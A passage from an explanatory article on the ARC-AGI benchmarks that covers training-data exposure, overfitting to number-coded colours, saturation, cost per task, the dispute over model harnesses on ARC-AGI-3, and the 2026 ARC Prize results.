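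Nguyen and Trinh also worked with a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is closer in kind to o3. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03% after they trained it on 1,036 of its own successful solutions and changed the test-time procedure, for example by giving every task one long attempt before giving any task a second. They attribute most of the gain to the new procedure. This is a good reason not to attribute o3-preview's drop to training data, since its compute changed at the same time.

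These results suggest that more practice on real ARC tasks can raise a score on a hidden test set by a few points, but we can't tell from them how much OpenAI's 300 tasks affected o3's score. NVARC's model had already trained on millions of examples made from ARC-like puzzles, so Nguyen and Trinh measured how much additional practice helps a specialized model. The first 300 tasks might help a model far more if it has never seen such puzzles. Or they might help a large general model less, because it can work out the format for itself.

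Another approach is to look at how a model solves the tasks. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the released o3 and two other models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark in the same format, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the rules people gave with correct answers.

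In one puzzle, for example, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest values, sorted them by their number codes and picked the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer.

OpenAI said it had not trained this version of o3 directly on ARC, so direct practice can't fully explain such shortcuts. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models are overfit to how ARC-AGI-1 and 2 represent colours as numbers. Hidden tasks would not expose this overfitting, because ARC Prize sends them to models in the same number format as the public tasks.

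## When does a benchmark stop being informative, even with hidden tasks?

Kamradt thinks each version of ARC-AGI is informative only over a certain range of ability, and that hiding the tasks doesn't widen that range. In the MLOps Community interview, he compared the versions to instruments that measure a car's speed, though he said he was still looking for a good analogy. ARC-AGI-1 works well between 20 and 40 miles an hour, and ARC-AGI-2 between 40 and 80. The first instrument gives the same maximum reading for a car doing 60 as for one doing 70.

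Kamradt said ARC-AGI-1 was informative for scores between roughly 5% and 90%. When Brinkmann asked whether o3-preview's 87% counted as beating the benchmark, Kamradt said the score was "like a B plus".

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates systems. Kamradt's example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, on which developers announced scores of 88.8%, then 88.9%, then 90.1%. With that many questions, a score near 89% has a standard error of about 0.27 points, so a gain of 0.1 points could easily be luck.

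Luck matters more on ARC's smaller sets. If one system solves 90% of 120 tasks and another solves 95%, the second makes half as many mistakes, which could matter to someone relying on it. But the gap is only six tasks, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in seven.

Kamradt doesn't regard saturation as a failure. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a huge influence on AI from 2012, and developers no longer report scores on it because it "did its job". He credits ARC-AGI-1 with something similar. It went unbeaten for five years, and scores rose just as developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. He also thinks testers need a portfolio of benchmarks, because no single benchmark is enough to understand a model, even within that benchmark's useful range.

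### Why cost belongs with the score

Kamradt said that brute force could beat ARC-AGI-2. A program running in a data centre for a month could try combinations of grid operations until one worked. Hiding the tasks wouldn't prevent this, because the program could check each combination against the task's demonstrations without knowing the answers.

Such a result wouldn't interest Kamradt, who counts efficiency as part of intelligence. He said testers used to report a model and its score, but now also have to report how much computing the model used. So ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task.

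Chollet and colleagues verified a harness, the software around a model during a test, that the AI company Poetiq had built for Gemini 3 Pro. The harness raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. A reader who saw only the scores would miss this 38-fold increase in cost.

### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

In their technical report on the 2025 competition, Chollet, Kamradt and colleagues describe what they call knowledge-dependent overfitting, which hidden tasks don't prevent. Reasoning models can adapt to problems somewhat different from those in their training if they know the general subject. So if the hidden tasks are much like the public ones, a model trained on plenty of public ARC material can do well on them through familiarity, without having seen any of them.

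For example, a model might solve 70% of hidden ARC tasks but only 40% of equally hard puzzles in a format that is new to it. The 70% accurately measures how well the model solves new ARC tasks, but overstates its performance on unfamiliar problems by 30 points.

Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although they can't tell whether companies are doing it deliberately. Their evidence comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt presents grids as numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's written reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and described 6 as magenta, matching the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

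Numbers and colours are paired arbitrarily, so the model had very probably learned the pairing from ARC material. This is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence that exposure raised the score, since knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The report concedes that its authors cannot measure how large the effect is, and it treats the models' ability to adapt as real progress.

Testers could measure part of the effect by replacing the digits in hidden tasks with unfamiliar symbols and checking whether scores fell. That would detect the dependence on number codes that Beger and colleagues suspected, but not familiarity with the kinds of rules that ARC's designers tend to invent.

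### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games played on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions. A player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Kamradt explained in 2025 that the first two versions didn't require this kind of discovery, or remembering something from early in a game that still applied later.

According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. Each game has several levels, which combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways.

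The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level near the median among those who completed it. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the foundation squares the ratio:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25% and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. A system that tries everything until something works will score poorly even if it finishes. But thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so a system can still improve its score by using more compute.

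Typical human performance on this scale is also well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on semi-private tests. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

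### The harness dispute

OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it traced much of the poor performance to ARC Prize's harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

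OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

Both of those scores came from the public games, so the 38.3% isn't comparable with the official 7.8%, which came from semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% was apparently a semi-private score, since it was about four times the previous record.

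Chollet welcomed OpenAI's work. He acknowledged to The Decoder that letting companies use different settings raised "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

In September, Kamradt published results for a newer OpenAI model under both conditions in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserved its private reasoning and used compaction. These are the semi-private scores, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

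| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

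The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points.

With the provider's harness, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated for this model, since even turning reasoning off lowered its score by only about three points. With the standard harness, the scores were still within the range Kamradt had considered useful for ARC-AGI-1, but some of the differences between them may reflect how well the model kept notes. It scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, which is hard to explain by how well it could solve the games.

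Kamradt wrote that ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating AI from people. Instead, with the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It still cost more than people did. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, if it covered all 55, while the foundation had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

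### What hidden games can and cannot settle

Both columns of scores come from the same hidden games, so new hidden games would not show which harness is right. The disagreement is about what a score should measure. Kamradt said the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider's harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

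The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since it is the same for all of them.

The choice of harness also affects which model appears to be ahead. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness in December with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that harness, but 100% with its provider's harness.

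Retained reasoning and compaction are general memory features that help a model with any long task and contain no information about ARC. But a developer could fit a harness to the 25 public games by writing software that looks for the objects and goals that often appear in them. This would be the "developer intelligence" that Kamradt wanted to exclude.

Hidden games can expose a harness fitted to the public games, because it should do worse on games its developer hasn't seen. Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games, so fitting to the public ones doesn't explain its score.

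Results from public games alone are harder to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The method is general and may well work on hidden games. But the 99% is a score on public games, and the team used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

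Hidden games are less useful against a harness fitted to the overall format. Poetiq's harness raised a verified ARC-AGI-2 score, even though Chollet and colleagues described the harnesses of this kind they had seen as "domain-specific".

### The December 2026 results

The competition avoids this dispute over companies' memory features because its rules bar commercial models. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the best score, 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize.

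These scores are strong evidence that the systems can solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks they haven't seen. The private tasks had never gone to outside companies, and under ARC Prize's 2026 rules the programs again ran offline. A rise of 67 points on 120 tasks is also too large to be luck.

The scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem, because teams can practise on ARC-like puzzles without seeing the private ones. Faisal doesn't describe what the 2026 winners trained on, but NVARC, the 2025 winner, released 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered versions of puzzles. According to NVIDIA, this material meant the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), from another team, describes generating more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks.

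If Chen's system had similar practice, its 91.25% shows how well a system can do on one kind of puzzle with practice and adaptation during the test. For comparison, CompressARC, a 2025 program that learned only from the task it was solving, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The two systems probably differ in much besides practice, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are a little more encouraging about generality. Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The same teams did well in two very different formats, although they may have built a separate system for each.

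The winners also made progress on efficiency. In January, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching 85% was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still required new scientific ideas. The 2026 teams reached 85% within Kaggle's computing limits, though those limits apply only to the test and not to the computing a team uses beforehand to train its model.

ARC-AGI-2 had little left to measure by then. ARC Prize had already announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the benchmark's last year in the official contest.

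### The next version

Kamradt's working test for AGI is whether people can still find problems that they can solve and AI cannot. He doesn't think saturating ARC-AGI-3 is enough to pass it. In the September post from ARC Prize, he pointed out that its games have fixed goals and completely predictable rules, unlike the real world. He wrote that the foundation was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

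Scoring such tasks could be difficult. Kamradt noted in the MLOps Community interview that ARC answers are easy to mark, because a grid either matches the right answer or doesn't. A good summary has no single right answer, and human judgements of quality are hard to collect at scale. His favourite way of judging AI would be against physics, since experiments can test a claimed discovery. Such a benchmark would have no answer key to hide, but its makers might still need to keep the problems secret so that developers couldn't work on them in advance.
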